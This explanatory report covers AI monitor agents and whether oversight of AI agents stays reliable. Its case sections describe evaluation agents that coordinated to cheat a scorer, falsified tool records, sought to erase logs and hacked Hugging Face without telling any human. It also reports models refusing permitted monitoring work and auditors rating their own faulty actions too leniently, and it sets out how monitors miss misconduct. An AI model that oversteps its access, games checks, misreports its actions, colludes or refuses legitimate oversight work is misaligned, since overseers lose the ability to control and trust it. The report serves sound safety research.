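# Monitor agents that check other AI agents, and whether their oversight stays reliable

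## What monitor agents do and what stable oversight means

A monitor agent is an AI system that checks what other AI systems are doing or have already done, and reports or blocks whatever breaks the rules. Companies use monitor agents because their other AI agents produce far more activity than any staff could read. This practice raises the questions of how accurately a monitor judges and whether the checking still works after months of updates, copying and pressure to let things through.

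The agents in this report each consist of a large language model and the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. This loop lets an agent fail at one approach and try another with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot that answers one prompt has no such loop. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can also hold an action back until someone approves it.

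A worker agent, or worker, carries out tasks while someone checks its work. A monitor agent, or monitor, has the job of examining other agents' actions or records and reporting or blocking misbehaviour. The principal is the person or organisation both agents act for. The same model can serve as a worker or a monitor. As Reid and colleagues point out, one specification of an agent can run as many separate instances, each with its own context, so a company may well have a model checking copies of itself.

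The main reason to have AI check other AI agents is the volume of records. OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents went through tens of millions of agent records in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A person reading one record a minute nonstop would need nineteen years to read ten million. Failures can also spread through a group of agents faster than a person can step in, and Reid and colleagues expect review procedures designed for human speed to become backlogged. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that by December 2026 the usual practice was to have one leading AI agent watch another. The report was written after incidents that included OpenAI's agents breaking into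 Hugging Face in July 2026. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run in-house, and these monitors are often built from a developer's own internal models.

How much a monitor can catch depends partly on the worker. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An unchanged monitor can therefore become less effective because the workers have become harder to read. This seems to be happening already. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring relies on while testing new models before release, and found that many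 of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor placed before an action receives what the worker proposes to do (run a command, change a file, send a payment) and any context the harness provides. That context often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. The monitor can block a harmful action before it happens, which Taylor and colleagues call a core approach. But the worker has to wait, so the monitor must decide quickly and with incomplete information. It may approve a harmful series of steps because each one looks harmless.

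A monitor that reads the records after a session ends can review the whole session, but it can't prevent harm done during it. OpenAI's system, as Tarre described it in March 2026, worked this way. It reviewed both the tools the agent had used and its reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can get a change undone, or stop the next offence by getting a permission withdrawn, but it can't reverse the leak of a file. It also depends entirely on the log, the record of what the agents did and when. A worker that can alter the log can hide its actions from the monitor. A tamper-evident log removes this weakness, because anyone who checks it can detect a later change or deletion.

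Some misconduct does not show in any single agent's record. Two agents may each do something that is harmless alone but a breach in combination, or one may ask another for something it is not allowed to fetch itself. A monitor that reads the messages between agents sees these requests and handovers, and it can hold a message or cut a connection. *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's outline of research it wants to fund, describes collusion and cascading failures as risks of whole populations of agents, which methods designed for individual agents may not address. Collusion here means that a monitor and a worker, or several monitors, act together against the principal's interest. But a monitor that reads only messages will miss what agents do through a shared folder, where they can affect one another just as easily. Reid and colleagues warn that the messages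 can also drift into forms that people cannot follow.

Finally, a monitor can check another monitor, whose performance is measured by two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. The second monitor can overturn a bad verdict or prompt the principal to replace the monitor that gave it, but only if the information it receives lets it detect the error. If it receives only the first monitor's alerts, it can weed out false alarms but can't find misses.

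OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered design that starts with activation probes, which read signals inside the model as it runs, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each layer only passes cases upward, the later layers would not catch what the first one misses. OpenAI also lists audits of its current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which can expose these misses because they don't depend on an alert.

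### Who guards the guardians

The question of who should monitor a monitor is very old. The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, contrasts this with Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, the guards need their own guards, who need guards in turn, and so on without end, and Hurwicz noted that an infinite number of guardians is not usually available.

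Software monitors are cheaper than human ones because a company can start another copy whenever it likes, but adding levels of monitors doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Any chain a company can run has to end somewhere, and nobody checks the last monitor. The levels may also share a fault. A flaw in one specification repeats in every instance of it, so ten levels built on the same model may all miss the same thing. A whole chain can also become corrupt. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors, so each extra level of supervision added another person taking a cut.

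Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thought they acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. His other ways of stopping the regress also end with somebody who has a reason to act properly. Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt guards. Some guardians, whom he called "intervenors", refuse corruption on principle and have enough standing to discourage it in others. He also imagined a circle of three guards, in which the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. The circle avoids an infinite chain of guards, but it works only if being watched makes the guards truthful, which is the point in doubt. The three guards could also agree to look away. Economists have since worked out formal conditions under which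 such an arrangement can work.

### Three tests of stable oversight

Oversight is stable if no agent or group of agents gains by abandoning it, if it recovers after a lapse, and if it survives changes to the monitors.

An AI agent draws no salary and, as Reid and colleagues note, threats such as dismissal or liability do not apply to it. Here, an agent "gains" from an action if the action raises the score developers use to train it, makes the principal more likely to keep that version of it, or advances whatever goal its behaviour is directed towards. This definition does not assume that the agent has an inner life. Reid and colleagues likewise use "plan" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects.

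The test of gain is close to game theory's Nash equilibrium, in which no player does better by changing only their own strategy. Stable oversight requires more, because a monitor and a worker may both gain from a joint change even when neither would gain by changing alone. Hurwicz rejected some economists' claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself, because their argument counts only the moves that the rules permit. He wanted the analysis to cover the "true game", which includes every feasible move, legal or illegal. Suppose a designer gives a monitor two options, to report or to stay silent, and proves that the monitor does better by reporting. That proof doesn't establish that the monitor will report honestly if it can also rewrite the log. The analysis has to include every action that the agent's permissions allow, even those its instructions forbid.

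Recovery has to be tested separately because a monitor's good behaviour can depend on what the other monitors do. Hurwicz conceded that a normally law-abiding player may find no advantage in obeying the law once everyone else is breaking it. An arrangement can therefore be stable when all the monitors report honestly and just as stable when none of them do. To recover from dishonest reporting, it needs a way to detect the lapse and make honest reporting worthwhile again.

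The test of survival has no close parallel among human guards, because a principal can reset, fork or edit an agent but not a person. A reset returns the agent to an earlier state and erases what it has learned since. A fork runs two or more copies of the agent from one state, and the copies may then see different things. An edit changes the agent's weights (the numbers that training sets), instructions, memory or permissions. All three are routine maintenance, but each can remove whatever made a monitor reliable, such as its memory of a worker's past conduct.

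monika_j and Hobbhahn draw a similar line between skill and reliability. They want outside evaluators to test several claims about a developer's monitors separately, among them that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they deserve trust. A monitor may pass on detection and fail on trust.

### An accurate monitor in an unstable arrangement

An invented company has one coding agent, one monitor, a log and a human reviewer. The coding agent submits 1,000 changes a week, and 20 of them break a rule, typically by switching off a test that the code would fail. The monitor reads every change before it takes effect. It has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, so it flags 19 of the 20 violations and about 20 of the 980 harmless changes. The reviewer reads these roughly 39 alerts, confirms about half and dismisses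 the rest. One violation a week gets through, which is good by most standards.

Now suppose that the company, tired of delays, adjusts the monitor's instructions every month and keeps whichever version produced the fewest dismissed alerts. Nobody reads the unflagged changes, so misses don't count against the monitor. A version that flags only five blatant violations a week, and never a harmless change, scores better than the accurate one. The company will end up with a nearly silent monitor without anyone having intended it. If it also scores the coding agent on the number of changes accepted, both agents score better when the monitor is lenient, meaning it judges the coding agent's conduct more mildly than it deserves, even if the two never communicate.

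The arrangement would not recover from an accident either. If a faulty update cut the detection rate to 50 per cent, the monitor would flag 10 violations along with the usual 20 harmless changes, and the reviewer would get 30 alerts instead of 39. To the reviewer, this would look like a better week. The log might correct that impression, but the coding agent can write to the folder where it is kept. And when the company moves the monitor to a newer model and clears its memory, the monitor loses its notes on the coding agent's habit of switching off tests.

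The company can repair much of the damage without improving the monitor's judgement, since none of these faults lies there. It can stop rewarding silence, put the log and the monitor's notes where neither agent can change them, and have the reviewer read 50 unflagged changes a week, picked at random. It can also plant ten violations of its own among the real changes, as in the sting but on a smaller scale. The planted cases are much better at revealing a decline in the monitor's performance. After the faulty update, a random sample of 50 would contain a missed violation in only about four weeks out of ten, whereas the monitor's score on the planted cases would drop from nine or ten to around five within a week. The random sample is still useful because it can turn up kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, but it gives the reviewer 50 extra changes to read each week, more than the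 39 alerts that used to make up the whole job.

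## Two large agent teams of 2026 and how they were checked

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had around a thousand AI agents working together. Anthropic assembled its team deliberately and put controls in place around it. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they formed a team without the company's approval.

### OpenAI's July evaluation

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and had no approved way to contact each other. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks unintentionally had no honest solution, because the target could not be broken through the specified weakness.

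Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that the sandboxes shared, and late on 8 July one agent posted a request for help there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a copy of this message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

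Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the last day the investigators covered, roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, so the figures that follow describe only agents that had found the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

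The agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When the investigators sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents also set up checks on one another. They named owners for shared resources and could call for a "hold" or a veto before a risky step. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so others could verify the sender. Compliance was uneven. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even when these checks worked, they mostly protected the group's effort to cheat.

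Cheating meant deceiving the scorer, the program that would grade the tasks. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without breaking into anything. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and inferred from it that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have passed by simply handing in the flags. But because the agents had no honest way to pass, expecting a check gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into defeating the check they expected.

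Several of these projects depended on agents giving up their own chances of success. An experiment might permanently ruin one agent's task while giving the others useful information, so recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left to run it. Some volunteered readily and others gave in under pressure. Many believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. But one agreed even though it had a very large budget left and had objected that ending its run would forfeit its chance. Predictions based on the agents' individual scores would have underestimated the number of volunteers. This is a practical reason for tests of stable oversight to cover what a group gains from misconduct as well as what each member gains.

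### How the attack spread

Hugging Face runs a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent gained the ability to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and others soon confirmed it. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack at that point, and within hours more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active had joined. By the afternoon roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. About 700 agents took part in all.

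The investigators had AI agents sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though they found such AI analysts unreliable and had no time to check this result closely. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its source code, while only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour and 21 to helping their peers. If the sorting is roughly right, most agents did not need an order to join, because they already wanted what the attack was meant to get them.

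Few agents refused, even though many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond what the user had authorised. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had obtained illegitimately. A third noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can show that agents often knew they were breaking the rules but can't give a rate.

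In one case, an objection did stop an agent. The agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The veto blocked only that method, and both agents remained in a group that was breaking into a company's servers.

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not try to find a way. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority to report to.

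None of the roughly 1,200 agents spoke up, though they had the opportunity. They were workers with a hacking task and no apparent duty to report, so their silence can't be used to estimate the miss rate of a monitor built on the same models. It is evidence against the hope that, in a large enough team, some agent will speak up without being told to.

### Records that the agents altered or lost

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified tool records, entries that misstate what a tool did or what it returned. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find. A larger share of the agents, at least 20 per cent, clearly expressed interest in tampering. They wanted to be able to mislead the scorer about future actions, and those that had already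 seen a flag illegitimately also wanted to erase the entries that showed it. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite its past record by 13 July.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by people. They also showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. This helped the investigators a great deal, because the agents often stated their motives outright in it. The advantage is fragile because it depends on agents leaving the most revealing part of the record alone, which is one reason to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

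Some records disappeared without any agent falsifying them. The agents' containers, the closed environments in which their commands ran, reset in several waves between 9 and 11 July. A reset wiped recent activity from the agent's transcript, which is partly why most transcripts lack a small part of what the agent did. Messages on the board survived because the board was outside the containers, so agents began copying their notes there to protect them from resets. The board could therefore preserve things that were missing from the transcript a monitor would read. Some agents tried to trigger a reset deliberately to erase incriminating entries, apparently without success.

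OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board only days before. In late June, agents were already leaving messages in the same internal service, and one had obtained administrator rights to it. On 4 July, their heavy activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given the agents those rights, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. New runs started at about 21:00 on 7 July. These agents no longer had what the earlier ones had learned from one another, but they still had impossible tasks and a shared service, and by 17:00 the next day they were exchanging messages on another board that preceded the main one.

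At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the attacking agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended them, but do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the investigation left out

The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The report by Wijk and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of how well they were monitored. It gives no detection rate for OpenAI's monitors. According to the report, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally restrict GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking because the evaluation was meant to measure that ability.

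OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after the period ended. The company could redact anything that was not already public. It withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, and let the investigators quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning directly. The investigators state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they marked this in the text.

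METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at around $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by the substance. Such a worry would tend to make a report milder, so it gives little reason to doubt the findings that embarrass OpenAI and somewhat more reason to question the report's emphasis.

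### Anthropic's team of a thousand agents

Anthropic's team instead worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of this kind, which its model Claude had written over 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), that proof ran to 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long.

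One agent led the team and 999 helped. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from the first proof. It also gave them a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic assigned the roles of lead and helper but otherwise left the agents to organise themselves. It placed controls at several points between an agent's decision to act and the finished proof.

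The outermost layer was the sandbox, and each agent had its own, with no internet access. A sandbox protects the outside world by leaving the agent no way to reach it, but it doesn't judge the agent's conduct or raise an alarm. It works only if someone has sealed it properly, as Anthropic had learned a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration left an outside firm's evaluation environment connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on this one layer of defence when it needed several.

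Each sandbox could connect only to a gateway, a program that ran outside all the sandboxes. The gateway carried the agents' calls to the Claude model, their changes to the shared proof files and their queries to the database, so all approved communication between agents passed through a program that none of them ran. A gateway can block types of traffic it was not built to carry, but it will pass on a harmful note inside a permitted query unless something also checks the contents.

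That was partly due to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It checked every shell command (a text instruction to the computer) and every file edit before either took effect. This included the agents' database queries, which they ran through the shell. Like any monitor that checks actions before they happen, the classifier could still let through a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps.

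An offline monitor reviewed all of the team's actions after the fact. This was broad coverage by Anthropic's recent standards. Anthropic acknowledges that before the summer's incidents, it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats monitoring after the fact and blocking as separate protections.

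The last control was a grader that checked the proofs agents submitted to the shared files. Lean rejects an invalid step regardless of what an agent argues, and few kinds of work can be tested so strictly. But the grader checked only the finished proofs, not how agents produced them. If an agent had deleted another agent's notes while producing a valid proof, only the classifier or the offline monitor could have flagged the deletion.

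Evidence of what controls like these catch, and who reads their alarms, comes from Anthropic's evaluations and training earlier in the year, not from the proof team. In its evaluations, Anthropic uses a real-time classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags such an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, the monitors found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

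Oversight can also fail when people dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for defects in its training environments, the sets of tasks on which its models practise. One such defect is a task that a model can pass by cheating. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A monitor's detection rate does not reflect these mistakes, because the monitor did flag the defects. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

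### What a comparison can support

These two cases don't show whether Anthropic's controls would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the teams ran on different models and had different work to do. OpenAI's agents had instructions to break into software, and many had a task that nobody could complete honestly. Anthropic's agents had to prove statements that an earlier Anthropic team had already proved. They also had an official place to share what they knew, whereas OpenAI's agents could communicate only by breaking their isolation. Any of these differences might matter more than the monitoring.

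Anthropic has some experimental evidence about one of them. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could pass by cheating, then tested it in simulations, some of which drew on the July incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. So rewarding a model for cheating in training can produce this kind of behaviour. It is unknown whether that happened with OpenAI's research model, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how its behaviour arose. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a model, which makes sense even if impossible tasks were only part of the problem.

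In both cases, the agents planned much of their work in a shared store of messages, so one agent's transcript might show an assignment without the plan it belonged to. To understand the July incident, investigators had to trace messages back to the agents that had written and read them. They did this in August, using a copy of the board that OpenAI had made on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Anthropic's design sent the equivalent traffic through a known gateway from the start, so it was at least clear where a monitor should look.

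The evidence also comes from different kinds of sources, which makes the two records hard to compare. Outsiders searched OpenAI's transcripts for misconduct, within limits that OpenAI set. The account of the proof team comes from the company that built the model, designed the controls and decided what to publish, though that is no reason to disbelieve it.

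## Errors and leniency of a single monitor

Neither of these cases gives a detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of what the agents did wrong. To measure how well a monitor judges, researchers need records that people have already sorted into good and bad. In October 2025, METR built such a collection from logs of leading models working on METR's own test tasks, and human reviewers labelled a subset of the logs for misbehaviour.

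In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used this collection to test five models as auditors, their word for monitors that read finished records. METR had already tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were newer. Hall and Thompson kept their instructions close to METR's to compare the results, and they added a second collection of risky actions agents had taken while working for ordinary users.

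### How much the auditors caught

METR's labels cover two main kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to get the score without doing the work. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solved programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the program that would grade it, and changed the grading function so that every answer passed. All the auditors flagged this log. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming to hide an ability, for instance to avoid a penalty for having a dangerous skill.

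An auditor's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Most monitors can be set to flag more or less readily, so Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* (2026), a summary of the study, gives 98 per cent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

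The gap between the two is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that rewrites its grader leaves the rewritten file behind, whereas an agent that sandbags may leave only a wrong answer, which looks like an honest mistake. The sandbagging figure is also less certain, because most of those cases came from models instructed to sabotage their work, with the instruction then edited out of their reasoning. An agent that decided to underperform without being told might leave different traces, which could be easier or harder to spot.

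Both figures measure agreement with human reviewers. If a trick fooled the reviewers, they labelled the log harmless, so the test records a false alarm for an auditor that caught the trick and no error for one that missed it. The test therefore can't measure how well auditors catch misconduct too subtle for the reviewers, which is the kind a company would most like help with.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to act as monitors. Hall and Thompson suspect that rewording the request would have made them comply, but did not try it because it would have spoiled the comparison. A company that switched its monitor to one of these models and kept the old instructions might get no verdicts. That would be a nuisance if its software treated a missing verdict as an alarm, but a serious gap in oversight if it treated one as a pass.

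### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks and 1 per cent of them involve misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 80 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These rates are about what the best auditors managed on sandbagging. The monitor flags 800 of the 1,000 bad runs and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 14 per cent of its 5,750 flags are correct.

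The monitor hasn't become any worse at judging. Harmless runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of error on them produces more flags than a high rate of success on the bad ones. The share of runs that are bad, known as the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the monitor:

| Share of the 100,000 runs that are bad | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
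|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 800 | 4,950 | 14 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6 per cent |

The top row has the same proportions as a figure that OpenTools takes from the study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The bottom row may be closer to what monitors will face in future. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a recent report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When workers cheat less often, a larger share of an unchanged monitor's flags are false alarms.

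Somebody still has to read the flags. At ten minutes each, the 5,750 in the example would take one person about six months of full-time work. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 86 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who has just seen many false alarms has good reason to expect another. Anthropic's reviewers may have been in this position when they dismissed some correct flags about flawed training environments. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real flags, the monitor and its reviewers together catch 60 per cent of the misbehaviour instead of 80.

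The problem gets worse when a monitor checks every action before it happens. Suppose a run has 100 actions and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. If its errors are independent, nearly 10 per cent of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm, and each false alarm holds up the worker. To keep that figure at 5 per cent, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 2,000.

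The company could set the monitor to flag fewer runs. At a base rate of 1 per cent, half of its flags would be real if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.8 per cent with no loss of detection, but there is usually some loss. The company could also have a second monitor check the flagged runs. If the second had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would pass on 640 real flags and about 250 false ones, so 72 per cent of the flags reaching reviewers would be real. But 360 bad runs would get through, up from 200, and the second monitor would remove far fewer false flags if both tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

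Better training can reduce false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and find behaviour that the researchers had hidden in them. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. It did better once a judge compared pairs of investigations and picked the stronger, but keeping false accusations rare also required training on targets with nothing to hide. When half of the training used such targets, the auditor scored slightly higher on audit quality than the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and above 99 per cent on a measure of not accusing innocent targets. That figure doesn't apply directly to a monitor reading a finished log, which can't follow up a suspicion by asking questions.

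Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the company knows its monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate, it can calculate how common misbehaviour is from the number of flags, without reading any of them. Of the 100,000 runs, 5.75 per cent drew a flag. If every run were harmless, 5 per cent would have. Dividing the remaining 0.75 percentage points by the difference between the two rates (75 percentage points) gives 1 per cent, which is correct.

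The estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, though. If that rate were actually 6 per cent and the company still believed it was 5, the same calculation would put misbehaviour at 2.3 per cent, more than double the true figure. A company can trust such an estimate only if it keeps measuring the false alarm rate on its own agents' harmless runs, because the rate from someone else's test may be off by a percentage point or two. Comparisons over time are safer, because a steady error in the false alarm rate shifts every month's estimate by about the same amount.

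### The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt needed more from their monitors than a simple verdict of good or bad when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had to know what the agents had done and why. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they gave most of the reading to analyst agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents of their own. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but snippets of the agents' reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and in practice they had to trust much of the analysis.

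The AI analysts made some mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. Rewording the instructions helped somewhat, but they believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. Without AI, though, they could not have completed the investigation in the days available.

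The analysts also tended to adopt uncritically the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attackers were using to coordinate.

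Neither analyst told an outright lie. The investigators had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception, but they could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind some of the attacking agents, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading many pages of agents colluding might make an analyst more inclined to collude. Cotra said the team did not believe its analysts had deceived it but had no way to confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

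Spot checks like the investigators' are better at exposing false statements than omissions. A person can look up a passage that an analyst quotes, but if the analyst leaves out the worst passage in a transcript of several million tokens, nothing in its write-up leads anyone to it. To catch omissions, the investigators would have needed to mix in transcripts whose contents they already knew, and they had only six days on site.

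### Leniency towards the monitor's own actions

The Hugging Face analysts were reading about other agents, but a monitor can be even more lenient when it judges its own actions, as happens when a company has a coding agent review changes the agent itself made before they take effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having models rate the same action in two different places in a conversation.

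Each message in a chat model's conversation is either the user's or the model's own. In the baseline version of the experiment, the researchers started a new conversation with a user message that contained the action and asked how risky or how correct it was. In the second version, the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, and the user asked for a rating in a follow-up. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same message. Because the action stays the same, any difference in the ratings comes from where it appears. The researchers call a milder rating in the second or third version than in the baseline self-attribution bias.

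The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released by 2025, on several kinds of work. In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers then checked the patches by running the software's own tests. In another, they planted comments in the code that nudged the model towards insecure solutions, kept only the patches that followed those comments, and asked whether each patch should be approved. Other tests involved scam emails and the leaking of confidential documents.

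The score for the correctness test is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen good patch above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In a fresh conversation the models scored 0.99, so they misranked about 1 pair in 100. The score fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100 misranked) when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier message, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when the model wrote and rated the patch in one go.

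The models rated their correct patches slightly too high and their faulty patches much too high, which made the two harder to tell apart. In one of the settings with planted comments, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a compromised patch when it was presented as the monitor's own. Some ratings reversed completely. In a simulation where a model forwarded confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of the act 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when asked as a follow-up. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

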